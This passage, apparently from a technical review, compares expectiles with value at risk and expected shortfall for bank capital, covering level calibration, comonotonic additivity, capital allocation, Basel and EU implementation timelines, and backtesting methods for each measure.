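A supervisor using expectiles would have to choose the level τ. Only the level 1/2, which gives the mean, has an obvious meaning. Daouia and Stupfler point out that a meaningful comparison of risk measures needs a different level for each, so reusing the 0.99 from VaR would be a mistake. For a normal loss, the 0.99-expectile is exceeded more than 4% of the time.

The usual solution is to choose the level at which a normal distribution's expectile equals its 99% VaR. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues give this level as 0.0014524 in the lower tail, or about 0.99855 in the upper tail. Fernandes and colleagues cite two 2017 papers for the same match, one of them by Bellini and Di Bernardino.

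For a normal loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 99% VaR is 2.326. The expected excess above it is 0.00339. The expected distance below it is 2.330, which exceeds the expected excess by exactly the VaR because the mean is zero. Dividing the expected distance below by the expected excess gives about 687.5, or 689 if the level is rounded to 0.99855 first. At this level, expected gains have to be nearly 700 times expected losses.

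This number is much less familiar than 2.3. Even a fund manager who compares omega ratios every month has no experience to help them choose between 500 and 1,000. But nobody derived the 99% level for VaR from first principles either, and capital is no more sensitive to the choice of ratio than to the choice of VaR level. Doubling the ratio from 500 to 1,000 raises the capital by about 9% for a normal loss and 27% for a Student t loss with three degrees of freedom. Moving VaR from 99% to 99.5%, which halves the frequency of shortages, raises it by 11% and 29%.

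Stating the ratio is better than stating the level, because levels of 0.99855 and 0.9995 look almost the same but stand for odds of 689 to 1 and 1,999 to 1, respectively.

The harder problem is that the match holds only for the normal distribution. James Ming Chen's formula for the matched level makes this visible. Fernandes and colleagues restate it in terms of the omega ratio, and with losses counted as positive it becomes

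τ/(1 − τ) = 1 + VaR / [(1 − α)(ES − VaR)].

If the mean loss is not zero, the numerator uses the VaR minus the mean loss. The denominator is the expected excess above the VaR, so the formula is the same calculation we just did for the normal distribution.

The next table applies the formula at α = 0.99. Its last column gives the chance that a firm runs short if it uses the normal match of 687.5 to 1, whatever its real distribution.

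| Distribution of the loss | Ratio that matches the 99% VaR | Matching level τ | Chance of running short at 687.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9,801 | 0.9999 | 3.7% |
| Normal | 687.5 | 0.9985 | 1% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 185 | 0.9946 | 0.28% |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 99 | 0.9900 | 0.15% |
| Pareto, ξ = 2/3 | 44 | 0.9778 | 0.07% |

Suppose a supervisor replaces the 99% VaR with the expectile at 687.5 to 1, treating the two as equivalent. A bank with normal losses would need the same capital as before. For a bank whose losses follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, capital would rise by more than half, from 4.54 to about 7.15. For a Pareto loss of at least 1 with ξ = 2/3, it would rise from 21.5 to about 125.

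The increases fall on the banks with the heaviest tails, as advocates of expectiles want, but a supervisor could not describe the rule as a 99% standard or attach any other percentage to it. Matching the level separately to each bank's losses would not help, because each bank's expectile would then equal its VaR and the new rule would require the same capital as the old one. Each bank would also have to estimate ES before it could find its level.

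Chen's formula is more practical in reverse. Fernandes and colleagues fix the VaR level and track the implied gain–loss ratio over time, in their case for cryptocurrencies. At the 99% level, normal losses give a ratio of 687.5. If the ratio falls towards 185, losses beyond the VaR have grown relative to the VaR, and the VaR has become a more lenient requirement. This is useful to know, but it adds nothing to the ratio of ES to VaR, which is 1.15 and 1.54 for the same two distributions. Most readers would probably find it easier to understand that the average loss beyond the VaR is 54% larger than the VaR.

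### Other ways to explain an expectile

Several defenders of the expectile explain it as a weighted average, like the one that gave 7.97 for the ten losses. *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality* (2026) describes it as a weighted equilibrium between positive and negative deviations, which can be pictured as a beam that balances when every weight to the right of the pivot counts nine times.

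Philipps (2022) expresses the same idea in *Interpreting Expectiles* by describing an expectile as the value that would be the mean if outcomes above it were more likely than they are. For the expectile that equals a normal 99% VaR, days with losses above it must become 687.5 times as likely relative to the rest. They then make up about 87% of all days instead of 1%, and the average loss equals the expectile, 2.326.

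This definition is clear, and it resembles a stress test, in which a bank asks how it would do if bad days became common. But which days count as bad depends on the expectile, so nobody can describe the scenario before calculating the expectile it is supposed to explain. The beam has the same problem, because the weights change as the pivot moves. With VaR or ES, by contrast, a bank can sort the days by loss first, then read off one loss for VaR or average the worst losses for ES.

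An insurer may find it more natural to think of an expectile as a premium. *Diversification quotient based on expectiles* (2024) interprets the mean-plus-loading formula this way, with the multiple of the expected shortage as a safety loading. At level 0.6 the loading factor is 0.5. The ten losses have a mean of 5.5, and their expected shortage at a premium of 6 is 1, so the 0.6-expectile is 5.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 6. A customer could follow this explanation. At the level for bank capital, however, the loading factor is 686.5, and the comparison with a premium no longer helps.

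*Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, by Werner Ehm, Tilmann Gneiting and co-authors, derives expectiles from an investment decision. An investor can pay a fixed price for an uncertain payoff. If the payoff exceeds the price, the state taxes the profit, and if it falls short, the investor can deduct part of the loss from other taxes. The investment is worthwhile if the expected profit after tax exceeds the expected loss after the deduction. The highest acceptable price is therefore an expectile of the payoff, and the two tax rates determine its level.

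For example, let the payoff be any whole number from 1 to 10 with equal probability, and let the tax on profits be 40% with no deduction for losses. The highest price x then satisfies

0.6 × (45 − 6x) = 4x − 10,

so x is about 4.87, compared with a mean payoff of 5.5. This is the 0.375-expectile of the payoff. In the convention that counts losses as positive, it corresponds to level 0.625.

Of all the readings, this one makes the expectile most useful, because it is the answer to a question someone might really ask. If profits and losses are taxed the same way, the level is 1/2 and the price is the mean. If losses are not deductible, a 40% tax on profits moves the level to 0.625, and a level of 0.99855 would require a tax of about 99.85%. Realistic tax rules thus lead to levels not far from 1/2 and don't justify the extreme levels that a capital rule needs.

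Parametric insurance also gives the user a reason to care about deviations on both sides. The policy pays according to a measured index, such as wind speed or rainfall, instead of the customer's actual loss. The payment can therefore be too high or too low, a mismatch insurers call basis risk. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) derives the best payment for each value of the index as an expectile of the loss given that value. The expectile's level reflects how much worse an underpayment is than an overpayment of the same size. The expectile needs no further explanation here because the contract's actual objective is to minimize the asymmetric squared error.

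Waldmann, Sobotka and Kneib (2015) reply in *Bayesian Regularisation in Geoadditive Expectile Regression* that, in statistical practice, researchers seldom estimate a single expectile. A set of expectiles at levels from low to high shows how spread out and lopsided a distribution is, and anyone who wants quantiles can compute them from the set. Bradley Efron proposed a simple way to do this in 1991, by counting the observations below each fitted expectile. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues developed a more precise method, for which a grid of about a hundred expectiles is usually enough.

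That works well for describing data, but a capital requirement is a single figure. A bank could make its expectile easier for a director to understand by also publishing the estimated chance of exceeding it. But that would describe the figure as a quantile, and the director might reasonably ask why the bank doesn't fix that chance in the first place.

### Whether people only need to get used to it

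In *The beauty of expectiles*, another of the 2013 replies to Kneib, Paul Eilers called expectiles more attractive than quantiles from almost any point of view. He wrote that quantiles "only have to offer their intuitive familiarity". If he is right, the objection should fade as more people use expectiles.

The history of the variance gives this view some support. Waldmann and colleagues suggest that expectiles are probably no harder to interpret than a variance, and finance relied on the variance for decades even though few people can picture an average of squared amounts of money. But people learned to read a variance by taking its square root and translating the result into frequencies, such as the rule that about 95% of normal outcomes lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The variances of independent losses also add up, which made the measure useful even to those who could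 not picture it. Expectiles have no such addition rule, and they can be translated into frequencies only when the distribution is known.

Familiarity can also make VaR seem more informative than it is. If losses exceed 10 million on one day in a hundred, that plain wording can lead a reader to mistake 10 million for the worst realistic loss. A bond with a 4% chance of default has a 95% VaR of 0, which is just as easy to understand but a poor guide to how much capital the owner needs.

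Even so, practice cannot remove the whole difficulty. An investor who learns to think in omega ratios will understand an expectile, and that may be enough for choosing between trades or setting a premium. But a supervisor usually starts by asking how often a firm may fail. Solvency II, the European rules for insurers, sets capital at the 99.5% VaR over one year, so that an insurer should run out of capital at most once in two hundred years. Even an experienced supervisor could not read such a frequency off an expectile, because it also depends on the distribution of losses. At odds of 687.5 to 1, the chance of a loss beyond the expectile could be 3.7% or 0.07%.

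For bank capital, then, the main difficulty with the expectile is its meaning, because it measures something supervisors have not been asking about. They could require that expected surpluses exceed expected shortages by some large factor, but they would need a reason to choose one factor over another. The only factor proposed so far comes from matching the 99% VaR of a normal distribution.

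## The case for expected shortfall, the measure bank regulators chose

Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst cases, gave supervisors a coherent measure that reflects the size of losses and is much easier to describe than the expectile. ES forecasts cannot be scored on their own, but the ES of a sum of comonotonic losses equals the sum of their ES values, a property that expectiles above level 1/2 lack.

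### Losses that rise and fall together

When two losses are comonotonic, the cases that are worst for one are also worst for the other. The quantile of the combined loss is then the sum of the two separate quantiles at every level. ES is an average of quantiles, so the ES of the combined loss is also the sum of the two separate ES values.

Expectiles do not. Suppose bond A loses 100 in 4% of cases, and bond B loses 100 in those same cases and in another 4%. The pair loses 200 with probability 4%, 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. If its 0.95-expectile is below 100, the balance condition is

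0.95 × [0.04 × (200 − e) + 0.04 × (100 − e)] = 0.05 × 0.92 × e,

which gives e ≈ 93.4.

| Measure at level 0.95 | Bond A | Bond B | Sum | The pair | Pair divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile | 44.2 | 62.3 | 106.5 | 93.4 | 88% |
| ES | 80 | 100 | 180 | 180 | 100% |
| VaR | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The expectile gives the pair a discount of about 12%, although neither bond ever gains when the other loses. This happens because the cases that count as bad depend on the position. For bond A alone, the extra weight falls on the 4% of cases in which A defaults. For the pair, it falls on the 8% in which at least one bond defaults, and A survives half of those. ES averages losses over the worst 5% of cases, and the same 5% can be used for A, B and the pair.

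The discount has a real basis, because merging can reduce the expected shortage. A bank that holds the bonds in separate companies, with 44.2 against A and 62.3 against B, has an expected shortage of 5.25. If it merges the companies and keeps all 106.5, the expected shortage falls to 3.74, because the money set aside for A can cover B's loss when only B defaults. A supervisor who cares only about the expected shortage could therefore accept the discount. But the gain comes from sharing capital, not from hedging, and a group could obtain it by merging businesses that all depend on the same factor.

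The discount is harder to defend when a bank uses risk figures to find concentrations. Emmer and colleagues describe a diversification index, due to Dirk Tasche, which is the ratio in the last column of the table. A value near 100% is supposed to indicate that the positions are almost comonotonic. The expectile index is 88% for bonds A and B, and exactly the same for two bonds that each default with probability 4%, where if one defaults, the other survives in a third of cases. This second pair is partly diversified, and its ES index at level 0.95 is 96%, whereas the ES index for A and B correctly shows no diversification.

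Defenders of expectiles can reply that expectiles are still additive under perfect linear correlation. If two losses have a correlation of exactly 1, one is a fixed amount plus a positive multiple of the other, so their expectiles add up by translation invariance and positive homogeneity. Two units of bond A have an expectile of 88.4, twice that of one unit, so a bank can't lower its measured risk per unit by buying more of the same bond.

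This reply is correct but weak, because every coherent measure passes the same test, and so does the standard deviation. Bonds A and B have a correlation of only about 0.69, even though A never defaults unless B does. Dependence of this kind is common wherever contracts have thresholds, as options and insurance layers do. Suppose that in the earlier example of ten equally likely losses from 1 to 10, a customer bears the first 5 of each loss and an insurer pays the rest. The 0.9-expectile is 4.83 for the customer's part and 3.35 for the insurer's, which add up to 8.17, compared with 7.97 for the whole loss. ES is 5 for each part and 10 for the whole. The expectile's discount here is only about 2.5%, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the portfolio.

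### Dividing capital among business lines

A bank that has calculated its total capital usually wants to divide it among its business lines, so that it can set limits and judge whether each line earns enough. The standard method is to increase one line by a tiny fraction and measure how fast the total requirement rises. That rate is the line's contribution. If the risk measure is positively homogeneous, the contributions add up to the total, by Euler's theorem.

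Write Lᵢ for the loss of one line and L for the loss of the whole bank. Under ES, with a continuous loss, the line's contribution is its average loss in the bank's worst cases:

E[Lᵢ | L ≥ q], where q is the bank's VaR at the same level.

Emmer and colleagues derived the corresponding result for expectiles from the dual form, in which outcomes above the expectile get the weight τ and the others 1 − τ. The contribution is the line's average loss under those weights. Rearranged, it becomes

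w × E[Lᵢ | L > e] + (1 − w) × E[Lᵢ],

where w = (2τ − 1) P(L > e) / [(2τ − 1) P(L > e) + 1 − τ].

The first term is an ES contribution, taken at the level where the bank's VaR equals its expectile. The second is a share of the line's mean loss. For a normally distributed loss, a ratio of 687.5 to 1 makes the expectile equal the 99% VaR, and w is then about 0.87.

This explains a result in Martin's *Expectiles behave as expected*, which derives an approximation for expectiles and finds that their risk contributions are essentially the same as those of ES. If every line has a mean loss of zero, the second term disappears and both measures divide the capital in identical proportions, provided their levels match. A trading desk's expected profit over ten days is usually small compared with its losses in a crisis, so the difference between the measures should be minor. It matters more for lending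 over a year. If two lines lose the same amount on average in the bank's bad cases, but one has an expected profit 1 million higher, the expectile assigns that line about 0.13 million less capital.

For bonds A and B, the expectile contributions are 31.1 and 62.3, a proportion of one to two. ES at level 0.95 assigns 80 and 100. At level 0.92, which corresponds to the 8% of cases that count as bad under the pair's expectile, ES assigns 50 and 100, also one to two. So the expectile's division is reasonable once the total is given, but it can mislead a manager who compares each contribution with the capital the line would need alone. Bond A needs 44.2 alone and 31.1 in the portfolio, or 70%, while the index for the whole portfolio is 88%. Emmer and colleagues treat a line whose ratio is below the portfolio's as a source of unused diversification. A manager who applied that rule to expectiles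 would buy more of bond A. Buying another fifth of a unit lowers the index from 88% to 86%, although it doesn't protect the bank against any loss and makes its worst outcome worse.

Emmer and colleagues concluded that "ES seems the best for use in practice". They did not think VaR's failures of subadditivity were serious for many applications, and considered it a greater fault that VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. They found expectiles less intuitive and objected that they may miss concentrations that arise from non-linear dependence. Tasche, one of the three, had co-written the 2002 paper from which they took their definition of ES, and he worked at the Bank of England's supervisory arm, though the paper does not represent the Bank's views. Readers can check the mathematics, but the paper does not estimate from real portfolios how much concentration an expectile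 would miss. The examples above show that the discount can be 12% or 2.5%, and a bank would need to know which is typical before treating this objection as decisive.

### What the Basel Committee decided

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks, had made its choice before that comparison appeared. It first proposed replacing VaR with ES in May 2012, in its *Fundamental review of the trading book*. The financial crisis had shown that banks held too little capital against their trading positions, and the Committee also found that the old VaR rule had encouraged them to take on tail risk.

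The Basel Committee's second consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), gives the reasons in more detail. The main one is that VaR cannot capture the tail of the loss distribution, while ES considers both the size and the likelihood of losses above a threshold. The Committee lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5% because it expected this to capture a broadly similar amount of risk and to produce generally more stable model results. The passage on the choice of measure compares ES only with VaR and does not mention expectiles.

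For a normal loss, the two levels give almost the same value. The next table compares them for other distributions and adds the expectile that equals the 99% VaR of a normal loss.

| Distribution of the loss | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | Expectile at 687.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | 7.15 |
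| Pareto from 1 upwards, ξ = 2/3 | 21.5 | 35.1 | 125 |

Moving from VaR to ES raises the figure by about 11% for the Student t loss and 63% for the Pareto loss, far less than moving to the expectile would. ES would therefore be much easier to introduce for a supervisor who wanted to replace VaR without greatly changing the overall level of capital. A lower expectile level would narrow the gap, but it would require less capital than before from banks with normally distributed losses.

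The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the 97.5% level and calibrates ES to a period of market stress. It also limits how much diversification can reduce a bank's capital requirement. The bank calculates ES once for all its risks together, and once for each of five classes of risk, such as interest rates and shares, with the other classes held constant. The requirement for the risks the bank is allowed to model is half the joint figure plus half the sum of the separate ones. The Committee noted in 2013 that the benefits of diversification can disappear in times of stress.

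Such a rule would also weaken the objection to expectiles. If bonds A and B belonged to different risk classes, averaging the joint figure of 93.4 with the sum of 106.5 would give 100.0, which halves the unwarranted discount. Under ES, both figures are 180, so averaging changes nothing.

The Committee's backtest still uses VaR to check the models, by counting how often losses exceed the 97.5% and 99% quantiles, as Emmer and colleagues report.

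### When the rules take effect

Daouia and Stupfler place the European Union's ES requirement in Article 325ba(1) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, an article that legislators added in 2019. Writing in April 2025, they give 1 January 2025 as the start date for several major regulators, but the EU and the United Kingdom both missed that date.

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) tells the history. The Basel Committee adopted the new framework in January 2016, revised it in January 2019 and set 1 January 2022 as the start, which it then moved to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan had put the rules in place by mid-2024. The EU postponed them twice, because it feared that its banks would be at a disadvantage while the United States had no rules. These are the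 dates as of December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Start of the new market-risk rules |
|---|---|
| European Union | 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 2027 for the standardised approach, 2028 for internal models |
| United States | proposed on 19 March 2026, no start date |

The Commission has used up its power to postpone the EU date, so it has softened the rules instead. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the adjustments will apply for three years from 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Banks may calculate ES weekly instead of daily, and a bank whose requirement would rise under the new rules may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase, so the change of measure need not change how much capital a European bank holds during those three years. The Commission is still preparing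 permanent reforms. Dealers want these to recognise more diversification across asset classes, according to Wilkes (2026), *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

Three US federal agencies withdrew a 2023 Basel capital proposal and issued new ones in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Bautzer and Wilkes point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that without a deadline, risk departments will struggle to get the resources to prepare.

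Even where the rules apply, most banks will not calculate ES for their capital, because the requirement covers only banks that use their own models. The others follow the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the risk weights. The Commission describes the adoption of internal models worldwide as very limited so far, and Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that the relief of June 2026 has done little to encourage their use in Europe. So although regulators chose ES, it has not yet replaced VaR in the daily work of most banks.

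### Where expectiles are used

Expectiles have been applied mostly in research. Daouia and Stupfler observe that the vast majority of risk management procedures still rely on quantiles, though interest in the alternatives has grown over the past decade.

Parametric insurance, which pays according to an index such as wind speed, is one of the more promising fields. The earlier derivation of the best payment as an expectile assumed that the insurer knows how much worse an underpayment is than an overpayment. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance*, remove this assumption. They give the customer a utility function, which describes how much each extra unit of wealth is worth, and look for the weighting that maximises expected utility after the premium. If α is the weight on underpayments and 1 − α the weight on overpayments, the level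 of the expectile is

τ = α² / [α² + (1 − α)²],

because they apply the weights before squaring the errors. A customer with α = 0.75, who weights underpayments three times as heavily, gets the 0.9-expectile.

Maier and Scherer prove when a best weighting exists and when it is unique. They also simulate hurricane insurance with artificial storm tracks to see how the best weighting changes with the premium and the customer's aversion to risk. The result is most useful for contracts whose payment varies with the index, because a single weighting then determines the whole payment schedule. If the contract pays one fixed amount, choosing the weighting is the same as choosing the payment, since every amount between the smallest and largest possible loss is an expectile at some level. An insurer could then maximise expected utility directly, without using expectiles. Maier and Scherer also examine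 payment schedules made of straight-line segments, which real contracts commonly use. Their paper proposes a design for future contracts and does not report on any in force.

In hydrology, *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* tested expectiles on a much larger scale, fitting three models of daily river flow to 511 river basins in the United States. It used the expectile's asymmetric squared error at levels from 0.5 to 0.975, and the GR6J model performed best at every level. The study shows that switching an existing model to expectiles takes little more than a change of penalty function, but it describes their use in hydrology as limited. Engineers design structures for a flood with a given return period, such as one expected once in forty years, and the size of that flood is a quantile. Adopting expectiles would therefore require new conventions for what counts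 as safe enough.

### Why so few institutions use them

Regulation is one documented reason banks use expected shortfall (ES) to calculate capital. Where the Basel standard applies, a bank with an approved model must calculate ES. It may also calculate an expectile, but that figure doesn't affect its capital requirement.

It is less clear why the rules do not use expectiles. The Committee published its reasons for preferring ES to VaR, but nothing in them shows that it considered and rejected expectiles. Timing may explain the omission, since the theorems on coherence and elicitability together only began to circulate around 2013, after the Committee had proposed ES. It is only a conjecture, however, that an earlier theorem would have changed the decision.

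Emmer and colleagues, Koenker and other critics likewise put their objections about meaning and comonotonic losses in writing, but it is still a conjecture that these objections kept banks and supervisors away from expectiles.

Regulators probably keep ES today largely because switching again would take so much work. Nearly fifteen years will have passed between the first proposal of ES and its start in the EU, and banks have spent much of that time building systems for it. A supervisor who now proposed a third measure would have to show that it improves on ES by enough to justify another long transition. The most promising improvement expectiles offer is that their forecasts can be scored directly.

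## Whether checking risk forecasts requires elicitability

A supervisor can check a bank's risk model by testing whether its forecasts fit the losses that followed, or by ranking it against a rival model on the same losses. Ranking needs a consistent scoring function, and therefore an elicitable measure. Since Gneiting proved that ES is not elicitable, researchers have disagreed about whether testing also needs an elicitable measure.

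Many people in finance took that proof to mean that nobody could backtest ES. *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2017) reports that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors chose VaR for its capital standard partly for this reason. The Basel Committee adopted ES for capital but kept VaR for checking the models.

### What the two sides claim

In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Szekely (2014) called elicitability irrelevant to the choice of a regulatory measure. They pointed out that VaR is elicitable, yet supervisors have never tested it with its scoring function and instead count the days on which the loss exceeded the VaR. People also routinely test variance forecasts, although variance is not elicitable. A score is also of little use for judging one bank alone. An average score of 1.85 is meaningful only when compared with another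 forecaster's score on the same losses, and banks hold different portfolios. Both men worked for MSCI, which sells risk software, and Acerbi had helped to introduce ES, but neither fact affects whether their argument is sound.

Ziegel's claim was narrower than the one her critics attacked. She accepted that tests for ES existed but objected that none allowed a direct ranking of forecasting methods. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) then conceded in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that elicitability is not relevant to testing a single model. Acerbi and Szekely agree that it helps in choosing between models. The remaining disagreement is about what supervisors should do. Fissler and colleagues note that a bank whose model fails must fall back on the regulator's standard method, which may be worse than the model it replaces, and a test of the bank's model alone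 cannot show whether it is.

In 2017 Acerbi and Szekely also qualified their own position. They defined a backtest as a function of the forecast and the loss whose expected value is zero for a correct forecast and rises strictly with the forecast. Integrating such a function over the forecast gives a consistent score, so every measure with a backtest in this sense is elicitable. ES is not elicitable, so it has no such backtest. It was therefore too strong to call elicitability irrelevant, since it is closely tied to whether one can test a forecast using only that forecast and the loss. Testing an ES forecast requires something more, usually a VaR forecast, and the practical question is how much harm that does.

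### Counting violations of VaR

If a bank's 99% VaR forecasts are right, each day has a 1% chance of a violation, whatever happened before. The number of violations in 250 days then has a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5. Nolde and Ziegel (2016) stress in *Elicitability and backtesting* that this holds under essentially no assumptions about the losses, which is true of no other measure discussed here.

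The Basel rules put a model in the green zone for up to four violations in a year, the yellow zone for five to nine and the red zone for ten or more. A correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time and in the red zone about once in 4,000 years. But a model with a true violation rate of 2%, twice what it should be, still falls in the green zone 44% of the time, so a year of data can expose only gross errors.

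The count also leaves out timing. Suppose a model has ten violations in 1,000 days, but four of them come the day after another violation. The violation rate is then 40% after a violation and 0.6% after a quiet day, so the model adjusts too slowly when markets become volatile. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the likelihood of the record under two separate rates with its likelihood under a single rate. For this record the statistic is 25.3, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

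Adding the coverage and independence statistics gives a joint test. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) cautions that only the coverage test suits a model that forecasts one long-run quantile, since such a model is not designed to follow daily changes in risk.

### Testing expected shortfall

Acerbi and Szekely proposed three tests in 2014. Let N be the number of days, out of T, on which the loss exceeds the VaR forecast at level α. With losses counted as positive, the first two statistics are

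Z₁ = 1 − (average of loss/ES forecast over the N violation days),

Z₂ = 1 − (sum of loss/ES forecast over the same days) / (T(1 − α)).

Z₁ and Z₂ both have an expected value of zero if the forecasts are right, and negative values suggest that the ES forecasts are too low. Z₁ checks only the size of the violations, so it has to follow a separate test of VaR. Z₂ checks size and number together. Over 250 days at level 0.975, 6.25 violations are expected. If there are nine, with losses averaging 1.2 times the ES forecast, Z₁ is −0.2 and Z₂ is 1 − 1.2 × 9/6.25, or about −0.73. Acerbi and Szekely found that the 5% critical value of Z₂ is close to −0.7 for a wide range of distributions, so this model would narrowly fail.

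The third statistic, Z₃, uses the whole forecast distribution. It converts each loss to a rank between 0 and 1 within that day's forecast, then estimates ES again from the ranks. The next table gives the power of the tests, which is how often they reject a wrong model, when set to reject a correct one about 4% of the time. All the losses follow Student t distributions, and the sample covers 250 days.

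| Error in the forecast | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | Count of 99% VaR violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses 22% larger than forecast | not applicable | 52% | 25% | 37% |
| Tail too thin, variance correct | not applicable | 9% | 31% | 7% |
| Tail too thin, 97.5% VaR correct | 73% | 29% | 63% | 25% |

In both rows with thin tails, the bank assumes ten degrees of freedom when the true number is three. The best ES test beats the VaR count in every row, but a different test is best in each row, and a supervisor does not know in advance which error a bank has made.

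A worse problem with Z₂, which its inventors reported in 2017, is that it is very sensitive to the VaR forecast. For a standard normal loss at level 0.975, VaR is 1.96 and ES is 2.34. If a bank reports the correct ES but a VaR of 1.80, the expected value of Z₂ is −0.35 instead of zero, because too many days count as violations. If it reports a VaR of 2.05 and an ES of 2.15 (8% too low), the expected value is +0.09, so the bank looks prudent.

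Their replacement uses a different quantity. For a VaR forecast v, let

R = v + (L − v)⁺ / (1 − α).

The expected value of R is lowest when v is the true VaR, where it equals ES. The tester therefore compares the average of R with the average ES forecast. A wrong VaR can only raise this expected value, which makes the test stricter, and small errors hardly change it. In the first example the expected value of R is 2.37 instead of 2.34. In the second it is 2.35, well above the reported 2.15, so the tester can see that ES was understated. Acerbi and Szekely call this a ridge backtest, because a step to either side of a mountain ridge leads down. The test resolves most of the worry about needing a VaR forecast, at least for a supervisor who cares only about ES forecasts being too low.

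Emmer and colleagues suggested testing four quantiles instead of ES itself. ES is an average of quantiles, so the average of these four approximates it, and a supervisor can check each one by counting violations. For ES at level 0.975, the evenly spaced quantile levels are 0.975, 0.98125, 0.9875 and 0.99375. For a normal loss, the four quantiles average 2.19, which is 6% below ES. For a Student t loss with three degrees of freedom, they average 4.08 against an ES of 5.04, a gap of 19%. The method is simple, but it leaves out the far end of the tail, where the case for ES over VaR is strongest.

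Other tests examine the forecast of the whole tail. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) applies one by Du and Escanciano, which weights each violation by its depth in the forecast tail, from 0 at the VaR to 1 at the extreme, and checks whether these values are correlated over time. Nolde and Ziegel object that such tests are not, strictly speaking, tests of ES. A bank could forecast ES correctly and still fail because it got the shape of the tail wrong.

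The backtest in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (Dimitriadis and Bayer, 2018) requires the bank to report only its ES forecasts. The tester regresses the ES of the losses on these forecasts, and good forecasts should give an intercept of zero and a slope of one. But nobody can estimate a regression for ES alone, so the tester estimates one for VaR at the same time.

All these tests assume a record length fixed in advance. A supervisor who looks every day and stops at the first bad result will reject far too many good models. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, solve this with a betting scheme. The supervisor starts with one unit of imaginary money and each day stakes part of it on the ES forecast s being too low. The stake is multiplied by (R − v)/(s − v), which has an expected value of at most 1 if the VaR forecast is right and the ES forecast is high enough.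 The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%, however often the supervisor looks. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) needs no VaR forecasts but assumes a particular kind of model for how volatility changes over time.

### Testing expectiles

An expectile has an identification function of its own, so no second forecast is needed. Each day the tester computes

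B = (1 − τ)(e − L)⁺ − τ(L − e)⁺,

the weighted surplus minus the weighted shortage, and checks whether B averages zero. Nolde and Ziegel divide each value by the forecast volatility, so that turbulent days do not dominate, and compare n × (average of B)² / (average of B²) with a chi-squared distribution.

At the levels a capital rule needs, this test works badly on a single year of data. One example is the expectile at 687.5 to 1, which equals the 99% VaR of a normal loss. Even with a correct model, one year in twelve has no shortage. In those years the values of B are all positive and fairly similar, and the statistic is around 214, against a critical value of 3.84. The test therefore rejects a correct model as too cautious in at least 8% of years, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

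A one-sided test for forecasts that are too low avoids this error but can miss a very large shortage. Its statistic is the sum of B divided by the square root of the sum of B². A huge shortage increases the size of both the numerator and the denominator, so the statistic can't fall below −1 in a year with one shortage, or below −1.41 in a year with two. Rejection at the 5% level requires −1.645, so a bank with only one or two shortages would pass even if it lost fifty times its capital in one day. With Z₂, a single loss of about eleven times the ES forecast leads to rejection, because the critical value does not depend on the spread of the observed losses. A supervisor could do the same for expectiles by simulating the statistic from the bank's forecast distributions, but the bank would then have to store a whole distribution for every day.

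Statisticians call these two faults size distortion and low power. *New backtests for improved expectile risk forecasts evaluation* (De Ita Solis, Lu, Mailhot and Meng, KeAi, 2026) presents tests designed to reduce both. They separate two properties that earlier expectile tests combined, coverage and independence. The coverage test checks whether the forecasts are right on average, using a simplified version of the statistic above with a single condition. The independence test adapts the Box–Pierce test, which adds up squared correlations between values on different days.

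Lu calls the tests' performance in simulated samples promising, and the team also applied them to S&P 500 returns. A supervisor would still want to know the tests' rejection rates at levels as extreme as 0.99855, where shortages are rare. The independence tests also rely on a location-scale model, in which each loss is a forecastable mean plus a forecastable volatility times a random shock, and the shocks all follow the same distribution. Dividing out the volatility leaves independent values to test. Lu warns that the method may suit other settings less well, such as stochastic volatility, where volatility has its own random shocks that nobody can forecast from past losses.

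Bellini, Negri and Pyatkova (2019), in *Backtesting VaR and expectiles with realized scores*, use scoring functions to test one model in absolute terms, which makes the distinction between testing and ranking less clear. Acerbi and Szekely point out that this approach can mislead. Suppose a model forecasts a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, while the true mean and variance are both 1. The model implies an average squared error of 4, but the actual average is only 2, so the score is better than expected even though the forecast of the mean is wrong.

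A test may also not show how large an error is. The violation rate of a VaR forecast shows whether the forecast is too low, but not whether the true VaR is slightly or many times higher. Acerbi and Szekely derived bounds for expectiles. If a bank reports 2.00 for a normal loss when the true expectile at 687.5 to 1 is 2.33, even a tester who knew the exact expected value of B could conclude only that the expectile lies between 2.01 and 5.83. R is much more informative because its average estimates ES directly. This favours ES for a supervisor who must decide how much capital to add, though the supervisor also has the losses and could estimate the expectile from them.

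### Scoring VaR and ES as a pair

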